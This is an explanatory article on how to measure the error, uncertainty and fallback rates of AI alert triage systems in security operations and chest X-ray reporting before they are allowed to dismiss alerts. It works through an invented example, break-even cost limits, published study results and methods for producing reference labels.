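# Measuring the error, uncertainty and fallback rates of AI alert triage systems before letting them act

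## What an alert triage system decides and which rates describe it

Alert triage means sorting alerts into those that need a response and those that do not. An alert is a message from a detector, a rule or a person that something may be wrong. For example, an intrusion sensor flags an odd login, a patient writes to a clinic about chest pain, or a sensor detects rising vibration in a pump. Most alerts need no response, but someone has to check them to find that out. Organisations have begun to give this first check to AI systems, many of them built on large language models (LLMs). These systems can either advise people or be allowed to close alerts themselves. Before allowing that, an organisation should know how often the system dismisses alerts that need a response, how often it escalates alerts that do not, and how often it gives no answer.

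### From alert to verdict

Much of the vocabulary comes from computer security, where alerts are triaged in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's networks and machines. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) separates two layers of this work. Detection tools turn raw logs into alerts, and screening then selects the alerts that deserve an analyst's time. A triage system does the screening. It cannot catch an attack for which no tool raised an alert, so its error rates cover only the alerts that reach it.

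For each alert, the triage system returns a verdict of dismiss, escalate or uncertain. "Dismiss" means that nobody needs to act, "escalate" means that a person should look, and "uncertain" means that the system does not choose between the two. Products use other names for similar verdicts. Stellar Cyber's *Alert Auto Triage* has four: True Positive, Benign (True Positive), False Positive and Inconclusive. Inconclusive means that the evidence is insufficient or conflicting and a person should review the alert. The agent in Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* returns only a true or false positive, with a confidence level.

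Sometimes the system produces no usable verdict because the model times out, its reply does not fit the expected format, or a log source fails to respond. The surrounding software still has to handle the alert, so it applies a default. If the design did not intend a default for that alert, the outcome is an unexpected fallback. Unexpected fallbacks need a separate count because a crashed run that ends in "dismiss" can look identical in the records to a dismissal based on the model's verdict.

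Products differ widely in what happens after the verdict. Google's agent gives the analyst the verdict, an explanation and suggested next steps, and the analyst decides what to do. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent resolves alerts itself when it classifies them as false alarms, and leaves open the ones it classifies as malicious. The product in Elastic's *Journey to AlertZero* adds a note to each alert with a classification, a confidence score and its reasons. It can also close alerts that it classifies as false positives above a chosen confidence, but this auto-close function is off until the customer turns it on. Turning it on grants the product action authority, which is permission for a verdict to take effect without a person approving it first.

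Nearly all the danger comes from letting the system dismiss alerts. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a wrong escalation goes to someone who can correct it, while a closed alert may get no further review. They ran five common designs of LLM agent on 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack scenario. The agents searched about as often before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, but four of the five retrieved fewer records before dismissing.

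### Shadow mode

Shadow mode means running the system on live alerts and recording its verdicts while people decide as before. In medicine this is usually called a silent trial. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) defines it as integrating an AI system into the operational systems it is meant for without affecting patient care. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a strict version, a chest X-ray evaluation in Britain's National Health Service in which radiologists and other clinicians could not see the AI's outputs and the evaluators reviewed them afterwards.

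Hiding the outputs protects patients and helps keep the measurement from being biased. An analyst who has already read "dismiss, 97 percent confident" may go along with it, and then the human decision is no longer an independent check on the machine. Elastic advises customers to begin with visible notes and tags, leave auto-close off, and compare the results with how their analysts would handle the same alerts. This is sensible, but it is a weaker test than strict shadow mode unless the analysts decide before they open the note.

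Live traffic has an advantage over a stored test set. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that in hospitals, shadow-mode data reflect the case mix and working conditions the system will encounter in use, which older training data may not capture.

The other advantage of shadow mode lasts only until the system is given authority to dismiss alerts. Until then, a person still decides every alert, including those the system would have dismissed, so a wrong dismissal can come to light without extra effort. Afterwards, people still see the escalated and uncertain alerts, but missed cases are by definition among the dismissed ones, which nobody opens unless the organisation pays someone to re-check a sample.

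Each verdict needs a reference label, the answer treated as correct, before it can be scored. Establishing that label is separate work with its own difficulties. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 studies that met its criteria among 891 articles. Most of the 75 reported technical performance metrics, but far fewer described checking the outputs against what was clinically true on site.

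### An invented month of 10,000 alerts

An example with invented figures helps to distinguish the rates. Suppose a triage system runs in shadow mode for one month and processes 10,000 alerts, and it later becomes clear which were action-needed alerts, meaning that they required someone to act or to be called. The rest are normal alerts, which are routine and do not look like trouble; false-alarm alerts, which look like trouble but required no action; and low-confidence alerts that turned out to be harmless. An alert is low-confidence when the available evidence is incomplete or conflicting, whether or not the alert required action.

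| Invented month: type of alert | Dismiss | Escalate | Uncertain | Fallback | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal | 7,840 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 8,000 |
| False-alarm | 1,050 | 300 | 135 | 15 | 1,500 |
| Low-confidence, no action needed | 190 | 76 | 95 | 19 | 380 |
| Low-confidence, action needed | 5 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| Clear action-needed | 2 | 92 | 2 | 4 | 100 |
| **All alerts** | **9,087** | **515** | **318** | **80** | **10,000** |

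"Low-confidence" describes the evidence for an alert, while "uncertain" is a verdict the system can return. Of the 400 low-confidence alerts in the invented month, the system returned "uncertain" on only 101 and dismissed 195. Under this design, uncertain, fallback and escalated alerts all go to a person, so 913 of the 10,000 alerts would still need human attention after the system gained authority to dismiss.

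The base rate, the share of all incoming alerts that are action-needed, is 120 in 10,000, or 1.2 percent. Real base rates can be far lower. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement in one large SOC where about 0.01 percent of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

### The rates and their denominators

Every rate below is a count divided by another count. Most of the confusion in this field comes from the second one.

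| Rate | Formula | Invented month |
|---|---|---:|
| False negative rate, or miss rate | dismissed action-needed alerts ÷ all action-needed alerts | 7 ÷ 120 = 5.8% |
| False positive rate | escalated alerts that needed no action ÷ all alerts that needed no action | 416 ÷ 9,880 = 4.2% |
| Uncertain rate | uncertain verdicts ÷ all alerts | 318 ÷ 10,000 = 3.2% |
| Fallback rate | unexpected fallbacks ÷ all alerts | 80 ÷ 10,000 = 0.8% |
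| Agreement rate | verdicts that match the reference label ÷ all alerts | 9,179 ÷ 10,000 = 91.8% |
| Share of wrong dismissals | dismissed action-needed alerts ÷ all dismissed alerts | 7 ÷ 9,087 = 0.08% |

The seven misses are the five low-confidence and two clear action-needed alerts in the "dismiss" column. The 416 false positives are the harmless alerts in the "escalate" column (40, 300 and 76). Agreement is the 9,080 correct dismissals plus the 99 correct escalations. Uncertain verdicts and fallbacks don't count as agreement here, because an uncertain verdict matches neither possible label and a fallback is not a verdict. They don't count as misses either, because a person sees the alert.

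The false negative rate covers only true attacks and the false positive rate covers only harmless alerts, so a system can do well on one and poorly on the other. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of an AI agent that investigates security incidents, the agent missed 14 of 475 true attacks (about 3 percent) and escalated 85 of 319 harmless alerts (about 27 percent). Combining these would give 99 errors in 794 alerts, an error rate of 12.5 percent, which doesn't show how often the agent makes either kind of mistake.

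Textbook formulas need care when a system can answer "uncertain". Tsegai and colleagues define the false negative rate as FN/(TP+FN), where FN counts dismissed attacks and TP counts escalated ones. This is exact in their study because every alert is either dismissed or escalated. Applied to the invented month, the formula gives 7 ÷ (99 + 7), or 6.6 percent, because it leaves out the 14 action-needed alerts that ended as uncertain or fallback. The denominator used here is all 120 action-needed alerts. With this denominator, a system could lower its miss rate by answering "uncertain" more often, so the miss rate should always be reported with the uncertain and fallback rates.

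Ndichu and colleagues define a related quantity for SOCs as a whole, the uninvestigated rate, which is the number of alerts on which nobody made a decision divided by all alerts. The uncertain and fallback rates also divide by all alerts, but they count alerts that a person goes on to decide in the invented month.

### Missed cases and wrong dismissals

The miss rate and the share of wrong dismissals have the same numerator but different denominators. In the invented month, the same seven alerts produce a miss rate of 5.8 percent and a share of wrong dismissals of 0.08 percent. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 99.92 percent of the system's dismissals were correct, even though the system would have closed more than one in twenty of the cases that mattered.

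The share of wrong dismissals is the chance that a closed alert should have stayed open, and the miss rate is the chance that an alert about a real problem gets closed. Adding normal alerts that are easy to dismiss lowers the share of wrong dismissals without changing the miss rate. If another 8,000 normal alerts arrived in the invented month and the system handled them as it did the first 8,000, the share of wrong dismissals would fall from 0.08 to 0.04 percent, even though the system had become no better at recognising real problems. The miss rate would stay at 5.8 percent.

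Published results show the same gap. Tsegai and colleagues built an improved agent, AIDA, in which separate LLM roles propose, challenge and judge each verdict before an alert can close. AIDA dismissed 7 of 225 attack alerts, a miss rate of 3.1 percent, while 99.3 percent of its dismissals were right, so 0.7 percent were wrong. The share of wrong dismissals can also be larger than the miss rate. Most of the alerts in *SIR-Bench* are real attacks, and the agent tested on it missed 14 of them. That is 2.9 percent of the attacks, but it works out to 5.6 percent of the agent's 248 dismissals. Someone who remembers only that "about 3 percent were wrong" can't tell whether that was a share of attacks or of dismissals.

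The unit of counting also matters, because one attack can raise several alerts. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) placed an LLM behind a set of security detectors and examined 59 alerts in which the evidence shown to the model included part of an attack. Depending on the run, the model closed 21 to 31 of them. Some of those attacks still had another alert open, so 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had caught disappeared from the analysts' queue entirely. A miss rate can be based on either alerts or attacks. The rates in the invented month are based on alerts.

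All of these figures depend on someone having checked the dismissed alerts. If the system in the invented month had been allowed to dismiss alerts from the start, people would have received 913 alerts and found 113 that needed action. The other seven that needed action would have been among the 9,087 closed alerts that nobody had opened, and the month's records would have shown a miss rate of zero.

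### Two meanings of "false positive"

Security teams also call an alert a "false positive" when a detection rule fires on harmless activity. In Stellar Cyber's list of verdicts, for example, False Positive is the label for an alert triggered by normal or authorised activity. The error is in the detection rule, so a triage system that returns this label on a harmless alert is correct.

Microsoft writes that in most organisations more than 90 percent of the emails that users report turn out to be false positives, meaning that they are harmless. This figure doesn't measure the agent's accuracy. The invented month contains 9,880 false positives in this sense and 416 in the sense of the table, where a false positive is a harmless alert that the triage system escalated. *SIR-Bench* reports a "false positive rejection" of 73.4 percent, which mixes the two senses. It is the share of harmless alerts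 that the agent correctly rejected, so the false positive rate as defined here is the remaining 26.6 percent.

Some alerts fit neither word well. Google's example is a malicious string in a log that came from an outside firm hired to test the organisation's defences. The detector identified the technique correctly, but no real attack was under way. Stellar Cyber's Benign (True Positive) verdict covers roughly this kind of case. Defining the rates by action-needed alerts avoids part of the difficulty, which is a good reason to do so.

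### Agreement and the system that dismisses everything

Vendors often report the rate at which the agent and a human analyst agree on the same alert, which Google's *Be one step ahead* calls "verdict alignment". This rate is easy to collect and understand, but it is nearly useless by itself where real threats are rare.

In the invented month, a program that dismissed every alert without reading it would be right on all 9,880 alerts that needed no action and would miss all 120 that did. Its agreement rate would be 98.8 percent, seven points higher than the triage system's 91.8 percent. It would have no false positives, uncertain verdicts or fallbacks, and 98.8 percent of its dismissals would be correct.

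The reason is visible once agreement is written as a weighted average, with the base rate as the weight:

agreement = base rate × share of action-needed alerts escalated + (1 − base rate) × share of other alerts dismissed

The triage system's agreement in the invented month is 0.012 × 82.5% + 0.988 × 91.9% = 91.8%. Action-needed alerts can move this total by at most 1.2 points. Agreement would rise by 0.2 points if the system learned to escalate all 120 of them, but by 8 points if it learned to dismiss every harmless alert instead. A team that tuned the system for agreement would therefore have a strong incentive to wrongly prioritize dismissing harmless alerts over escalating the ones that need action.

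Work saved has the same weakness. Tsegai and colleagues note that a system that dismissed every alert would send nothing to analysts but miss every attack. Of the agent designs they tested, the one that sent the fewest alerts to analysts, 8.5 percent, dismissed 54.2 percent of the attack alerts. The LLM in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* closed about 90 percent of the false-positive alerts, but it also closed attacks. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* observed that Google had disclosed the number of alerts its agent handled and the claimed time saving, but no false-positive rates.

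A program that dismisses every alert scores exactly one minus the base rate, so the agreement that a real system has to beat varies with the base rate. It is 99.99 percent at a base rate of 0.01 percent, 82 percent on the 1,247 alerts that Tsegai and colleagues used, and only 40 percent on *SIR-Bench*. CrowdStrike (2025) announced that its Charlotte AI Detection Triage works with "over 98% accuracy", which a footnote defines as the share of triage decisions that match those of the company's own experts. A CrowdStrike blog post from the same day calls the figure an agreement rate, which is the better name. If those experts judged fewer than 2 percent of the alerts to be real threats, dismissing every alert would also have scored over 98 percent. The announcement gives neither the base rate nor the miss rate, so a buyer would have to ask for both.

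## Why missed action-needed cases must be close to zero, and how to set the limit

A buyer who knows the miss rate still has to decide whether it is low enough. That depends on what happens after each kind of mistake.

Reviewers can correct the 416 needless escalations in the invented month, and each correction leaves a record the team can use to improve the system. If the system is allowed to dismiss alerts, its seven wrong dismissals leave no such record. The intruder stays on the network, or the patient with chest pain gets no call, and the organisation may learn of the mistake only from the resulting harm.

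Having the system check its own work doesn't reliably solve this. Two of the agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested review their own verdicts before submitting them. One corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong, and the other corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. The agents tended to treat a lack of evidence as a sign that an alert was harmless. When their searches for surrounding activity returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88 percent of the attack alerts. AIDA, the improved agent, requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it.

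### The break-even rule

A simple cost comparison turns this difference into a limit. For a given alert, let p be the probability that it needs action, M the cost of missing it if it does, and R the cost of having a person review it. Dismissing the alert has an expected cost of p × M. Escalating it costs R, whether or not it turns out to need action. If the reviewer always recognises an action-needed alert, dismissal is the cheaper choice only when

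p × M < R, which is the same as p < R ÷ M.

If one miss is assumed to be as bad as 1,000 reviews, the limit is 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 percent. An alert with a 1 in 500 chance of needing action should then go to a person, even though dismissing it would be right 499 times out of 500. The figure of 1,000 is an assumption, but a plausible one. At ten minutes each, 1,000 reviews take about 167 hours, roughly a month of one analyst's working time. A serious intrusion or a missed cancer can easily do more harm than the loss of that time.

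Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, derive almost the same rule for security alerts. Their rule escalates an alert when the probability of an attack is at least C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN is the cost of a missed attack. Both costs appear in the denominator because the rule counts the cost of a review only when the alert was harmless. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, their limit is 1 in 11, while the rule above gives 1 in 10. At a ratio of 1,000, the two limits are practically equal.

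Their formula can also be run backwards to find the relative harm of missed attacks and false alarms that a familiar cut-off implies. A team that escalates only alerts with at least a 50 percent chance of being an attack treats a missed attack as no worse than a false alarm. One of the rules they simulated escalates only at 70 percent or more, which would make sense only if a missed attack were less than half as bad as a false alarm.

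A system's confidence score can serve as the probability in the rule only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 1 percent of the alerts given a 1 percent chance of needing action do need it. Even with calibrated scores, a dismissal made with 97 percent confidence has a 3 percent chance of being a miss, which is 30 times the limit in this example.

As a safeguard, Chowdhury and Tanvir escalate every alert with high uncertainty, which they define as a probability between 45 and 55 percent. But with their limit of about 9 percent, all of those alerts would go to a person anyway, so the safeguard never changes a verdict. Uncertainty matters for alerts near the break-even limit, where a small error in the probability can turn a justified dismissal into an unjustified one.

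### Applying the limit group by group

The invented month passes this test on average, since 7 wrong dismissals in 9,087 is below 1 in 1,000. The result is different when the low-confidence alerts are separated out. The last two columns are measured in reviews, with each miss counted as 1,000 reviews.

| Invented month: dismissed alerts | Dismissed | Action-needed among them | Share wrong | Cost of misses | Reviews saved minus cost of misses |
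|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low-confidence | 195 | 5 | 2.6% | 5,000 | −4,805 |
| All others | 8,892 | 2 | 0.02% | 2,000 | +6,892 |
| **All dismissals** | **9,087** | **7** | **0.08%** | **7,000** | **+2,087** |

The low-confidence dismissals are at about 26 times the limit, but this doesn't show in the average because there are so many easy dismissals. Sending all 195 low-confidence dismissals to people would lower the miss rate in the invented month from 5.8 to 1.7 percent and raise the net saving from 2,087 to 6,892 reviews. The limit therefore has to hold in each group as well as overall.

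A group is useful for this purpose only if the system can identify which alerts belong to it before closing them. "Low-confidence" meets this condition because it describes the available evidence, but "clear action-needed" doesn't, since nobody knows until later which alerts are in that group. Teams can also group alerts by detection rule, by hospital site, or by whether the system's searches returned any records. Very small groups contain too few cases to measure well, which limits how finely teams can divide the alerts.

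Nobody knows exactly how much harm a miss does, so it helps to work out the level of harm, measured in reviews, above which dismissing alerts is no longer worthwhile. That level is about 1,300 reviews per miss for all the invented month's dismissals, but only 39 for the low-confidence ones and about 4,400 for the rest. A team could misjudge the harm by a factor of 20 and still conclude that people should review the low-confidence alerts.

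The break-even rule limits the share of dismissals that are wrong, not the share of action-needed alerts that are missed. In the invented month, a limit of 1 wrong dismissal in 1,000 would allow nine misses, or 7.5 percent of the action-needed alerts. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a larger gap between the two rates in an emergency department, where an AI missed one of only four cases of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) even though 99.7 percent of its negative results were correct.

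Ndichu and colleagues cite a base rate of 0.01 percent, meaning that 1 in 10,000 alerts matters. At that rate, a limit of 1 in 1,000 would permit dismissing every alert unread. An organisation that willingly pays people to read all these alerts is acting as if a missed attack costs at least as much as 10,000 reviews, so a limit of 1 in 1,000 is too high for it.

The rule also relies on averages, and saving 1,000 reviews doesn't make up for a death. An organisation that couldn't withstand or justify a single bad miss should also cap the number of misses. At the invented month's volume, there would be 1,440 action-needed alerts a year, so a cap of one miss a year means a miss rate of at most about 0.07 percent. The system should meet both this cap and the break-even limit.

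### When escalation triggers an automatic action

Escalations also become dangerous if they take effect without a person checking them first. If every escalation isolated a computer from the network or shut down a pump, 416 of the 515 actions in the invented month (81 percent) would be wrong.

The break-even rule still applies, with the two errors swapped. An automatic action is justified only if the probability that it is unneeded, times the cost of an unneeded action, is below the cost of having a person check first, including any harm during the wait. If an unneeded shutdown costs as much as 50 reviews and waiting does no harm, at most 1 in 50 automatic shutdowns can be unneeded. The invented system's rate is about 40 times that limit.

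Under this design, false positives need the strict limit. Misses need one too if dismissals also take effect automatically. If a person still decides on every alert that the system would dismiss, that person can catch the misses. An organisation should decide separately whether to let a system dismiss alerts and whether to let it act on escalations, since it may be good enough for one and not the other.

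### What a low miss rate costs in chest X-ray reporting

Some of the best measurements of what must be given up for a low miss rate come from studies of chest X-rays. Several companies and research groups want to give AI the authority to dismiss normal films by reporting them without a radiologist, who would then read only the rest. The studies report sensitivity, the share of abnormal films that the AI flags, and specificity, the share of normal films that it clears. If the AI can only flag or clear a film, its miss rate is one minus its sensitivity.

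In *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024) measured the trade-off on films from 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals. Two thoracic radiologists who couldn't see the AI's output labelled 1,231 films as remarkable and 730 as unremarkable. The researchers then calculated how many unremarkable films a commercial AI tool could clear at different sensitivity settings. The numbers of missed films below are calculated from the published percentages.

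| Sensitivity | Remarkable films missed | Unremarkable films cleared | Extra films cleared per extra miss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99.9% | about 1 | 179 (24.5%) | about 179 |
| 99.0% | about 12 | 344 (47.1%) | about 15 |
| 98.0% | about 25 | 385 (52.7%) | about 3 |

Raising the accepted miss rate from 0.1 to 1 percent nearly doubles the work saved. Raising it to 2 percent clears only 41 more films and adds about 13 misses, which is hard to justify unless most of the missed findings are trivial. Some are trivial, because "remarkable" includes findings no doctor would act on. If one miss were considered as bad as 1,000 extra readings, even the strictest setting would not be worth using.

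The share of dismissals that are wrong also depends on how common abnormal films are among the patients. Almost 63 percent of the Danish films were remarkable, while *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, which deals with preventive screening, cites a range of 1 to 20 percent for films with a pathology. If 5 percent of 10,000 screening films were abnormal and the AI performed as it did at the 99.0 percent setting, it would miss 5 films and correctly clear about 4,475. About 0.1 percent of its dismissals would then be wrong, compared with 3.4 percent in the Danish sample. Whether the AI would perform equally well on screening films needs testing.

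Plesner and colleagues used old films and called for a prospective study. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) have since reported a 12-month silent trial of a different product at five NHS hospital sites. Of 63,083 films, the AI classified 12,422 as normal, with a sensitivity of 97 percent and a specificity of 35 percent. Experts reviewed the films on which the AI and the radiologists' reports disagreed and found 31 clinically significant misses.

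The published rate of significant misses is 0.05 percent, or 31 of all 63,083 films, but most of those films would have gone to a radiologist anyway. Among the films that the AI classified as normal, the rate is 0.25 percent, or 1 in 400. By the break-even rule, automatic reporting would be worthwhile only if avoiding one significant miss were worth less than about 400 readings. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* reports a somewhat better result for ChestLink, which cleared 9,821 of 37,048 normal films and made 15 clinically significant misses, or about 0.15 percent of its dismissals. Both products exceed a limit of 1 in 1,000, but by less than a factor of three.

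Regulators have reached different decisions about such products. ChestLink received clearance in the European Union in 2022 to send out reports on normal X-rays without a radiologist. The Verge's *First autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU* reported that the developer claimed zero "clinically relevant" errors in pilot programmes and advised running the tool under supervision first. It also cited a 2020 letter in which two American radiology bodies said autonomous AI was not ready for clinical use. ChestLink's current owner says the product holds European certification for autonomous analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*.

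English law doesn't permit this. The NHS's *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)* says only qualified and trained people can be responsible for the clinical evaluation of such images, and that AI may support their decisions but not replace them. In January 2026, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) described autonomous AI as "not currently permissible or well-evidenced" and recommended stronger evidence for more autonomous tasks. In September, a national commission published its advice to the British government, which MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026) summarises as a staged rollout with continuous monitoring. The government has yet to respond, according to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Recommendations for a future regulatory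 framework* (2026).

A low miss rate alone would not be enough to let an AI system act on its own in England, because the law requires a responsible person. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* also notes the lack of an accountability framework for errors.

### Comparison with human reviewers

Human reviewers also miss action-needed cases. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* found that radiologists' reports identified 72.3 percent of the abnormal films and the AI identified 99.1 percent. For critical films, the figures were 93.5 and 99.8 percent. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities* compared an AI with two young radiologists and found sensitivities of 96.9 percent for the AI and 80.6 and 82.9 percent for the radiologists, although the AI's specificity was much lower. Demanding near-zero misses could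 therefore keep in place a human process that misses more, which is the best argument for using the human miss rate as the limit instead.

Matching the number of human misses isn't enough, because the AI's misses can be more serious. Plesner and colleagues set the AI to the same sensitivity as the radiologists' reports, 87.2 percent, so that each missed 158 remarkable films. Another radiologist then graded the missed findings without knowing whether the AI or the report had missed them. The AI had 27 critical misses and the reports had 14. A miss was critical if, for example, the grader would immediately call the referring doctor. The AI's critical misses fell to the level of the reports only when its sensitivity reached 95.4 percent, which lowered its miss rate from 12.8 to 4.6 percent.

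In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), Plesner attributes the difference to radiologists' knowledge of the patient's situation, which the AI didn't take into account. He concludes that an AI has to be more sensitive than the radiologist to avoid lowering the standard of care.

More human review can increase the number of missed attacks, according to a simulation in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026). The simulation models three detectors and an analyst who may have time to review only some of the alerts. The detectors flag 98.4 percent of attacks, and the analyst confirms 90 percent of the real attacks that reach review. Raising the reviewed share from 12 to 100 percent lowers the final detection probability from 0.971 to 0.885, because the analyst wrongly rejects more attacks. It also lowers the probability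 that a harmless event leads to action from 0.126 to 0.007.

These figures come from a model with assumed inputs, including the analyst's accuracy, so they aren't evidence of how real analysts perform. The result also depends on what happens to unreviewed alerts. In the model, they trigger an automatic response, so skipping review can't cause a missed attack. If the system dismissed them instead, the same inputs would give a detection probability of about 0.11 with 12 percent reviewed, and full review would raise it to 0.885. The simulation therefore supports letting some escalations take effect without review, but not dismissing alerts without review.

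Even reviewing escalations causes some attacks to be missed. With the model's assumed base rate of 2 percent, 10,000 events would include 200 attacks. Full review would cause about 17 of these to be missed but prevent about 1,170 unneeded actions. This is worthwhile unless missing an attack does more than about 70 times the harm of an unneeded action. Aljumaily and colleagues recommend an intermediate amount of review. However, both of their formulas are linear in the share of alerts reviewed, so if these harms are fixed, the best choice in this model is either the least or the most review possible.

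Reviewer error raises the break-even limit, but usually not by much. If a reviewer recognises a share h of action-needed alerts, a review prevents an expected loss of p × h × M instead of p × M. Dismissing an alert then has the lower expected loss when p < R ÷ (h × M). If the reviewer recognises 90 percent, a limit of 1 in 1,000 becomes 1 in 900. The reviewer would have to miss half of the cases to raise it to 1 in 500.

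The human miss rate is therefore better used as a minimum standard than as the limit. A system that misses more serious cases than the people now doing the triage shouldn't be allowed to dismiss alerts. But a system that only matches them may still dismiss alerts that a person could have caught with little effort. The 31 significant misses in the NHS trial were found because radiologists had reported something on films that the AI classified as normal.

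h should describe the alerts that the system would dismiss, because these may include action-needed alerts that people also find hard to recognise. h may also be lower when false alarms overload the reviewers. A team can estimate h in shadow mode if someone later establishes which of those alerts needed action.

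## Establishing the right answer for each alert, and what agreement with people shows

Shadow mode records the system's verdicts, but someone still has to find out which were right. In the invented month, the team knows which 120 of its 10,000 alerts needed action. Real teams have to work this out alert by alert, and their mistakes distort every rate they calculate from the labels.

### How to produce reference labels

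The work starts with a written definition of "action-needed". A security team might count an alert if, given everything known 30 days later, an analyst should have isolated a machine, reset an account or called its owner. The definition should also settle awkward cases, such as malware that antivirus software had already removed, before the team sees the system's misses. Otherwise the team will be tempted to decide that some of those misses didn't need action. *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), similarly advises makers of medical tests to construct a new reference standard independently of the new test's results, ideally before collecting any specimens.

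Two reviewers then label each alert without seeing the system's verdict or each other's label. They need the underlying evidence, such as the raw logs or the patient's record. If they read only the system's summary, they will miss whatever it left out.

If the two reviewers disagree, a third decides, also without seeing the system's verdict. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* reports that when Tse and colleagues assessed GPT-4's replies to patient messages, two paediatricians reviewed the replies and a third resolved their differences. Disputed alerts tend to be the hardest ones, so dropping them would make the system look better than it is. If the third reviewer can't decide, the team can calculate the miss rate twice, counting the unresolved alerts first as harmless and then as action-needed. With five unresolved dismissals, the miss rate for the invented month would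 be between 5.8 percent (7 of 120) and 9.6 percent (12 of 125).

The last step is to revise the labels as later outcomes become known, for example when an investigation traces a breach back to an alert that both reviewers had called harmless. The team should look equally hard for the outcomes of alerts the system dismissed and alerts it escalated. A good outcome doesn't prove that an alert was harmless, because an analyst may have acted on it and stopped an intrusion before it did any damage.

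Labelling all 10,000 alerts twice, at ten minutes each, would take more than 3,300 hours. Most teams will therefore label a sample, and some will look for labels that take less time to get. These quicker labels cause most of the problems described below.

### Reviewers who have seen the verdict

The quickest way to get labels is to show reviewers the system's verdict and ask whether it is right. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this approach in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators, who marked the themes in quotes from community conversations, some with labels suggested by an LLM and others without. The suggestions made annotators more confident but no faster, and annotators adopted them often enough to change the distribution of labels significantly. The LLM's measured performance also rose significantly when it was scored against labels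 it had influenced.

Experts looking for a definite fact also seem to be swayed by suggestions, though perhaps less than those annotators, who were crowdworkers doing a task with several plausible answers. In a mammography experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones. The AI was simulated, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, so the size of the effect may differ in real use.

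For a triage system, this bias hides misses. Suppose reviewers in the invented month see "dismiss" next to each of the seven missed alerts and agree with four of those dismissals. The labels would then show 3 misses among 116 action-needed alerts, or 2.6 percent instead of 5.8 percent.

### When nobody corrects the system

Some teams count a verdict as right unless an operator corrects it, without asking reviewers at all. Vieyra's *LLMs in Network Operations* describes a telecom operations centre where an LLM helped to diagnose 132,096 network faults. Of 4,485 feedback records, only 65 (1.4 percent) contained a human correction. The rest were tickets that closed automatically. Counting every uncorrected diagnosis in these records as right would give an agreement rate of 98.6 percent, although the records don't show that anyone checked those diagnoses.

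Vieyra thinks the low correction rate shows that operators trusted the system too much. That is possible, but an automatic closure looks the same whether the operator agreed, was too busy or never opened the ticket. The centre also treated a repair within 150 hours as a sign of a good diagnosis, but this conflicted with the operators' corrections in about 23 percent of power faults. Vieyra explains that operators corrected a wrong diagnosis and then fixed the fault quickly, so the original diagnosis was counted as good.

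This is weak evidence because it comes from one author and one site, and the post carries an automated rejection notice from the forum LessWrong. But the problem it describes doesn't depend on the exact figures. A team should count agreement only when a person has opened the alert and recorded a decision.

### Positive and negative percent agreement

In strict shadow mode, analysts record their own decisions without seeing the system's verdict, and comparing the two takes almost no extra work. But a decision made in a few minutes during a busy shift is not reliable enough to be a reference label. Analysts sometimes dismiss real attacks, and if the system dismisses the same attacks, those shared errors count as agreement.

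The FDA guidance keeps the two comparisons apart by giving them different names. "Sensitivity" and "specificity" are reserved for comparisons with a reference standard, the best available method of establishing the truth. For any other comparison, the FDA recommends a pair of agreement measures with their confidence intervals. Applied to alerts, they are:

positive percent agreement = alerts that both escalate ÷ alerts that the person escalates

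negative percent agreement = alerts that both dismiss ÷ alerts that the person dismisses

One example in the guidance compares a new test with an imperfect older method on 220 subjects, then gives the correct results. Here, the triage system replaces the new test and the person replaces the older method.

| System | Person | Alerts | Action needed | No action needed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Escalate | Escalate | 40 | 39 | 1 |
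| Escalate | Dismiss | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Dismiss | Escalate | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Dismiss | Dismiss | 171 | 6 | 165 |
| **Total** | | **220** | **51** | **169** |

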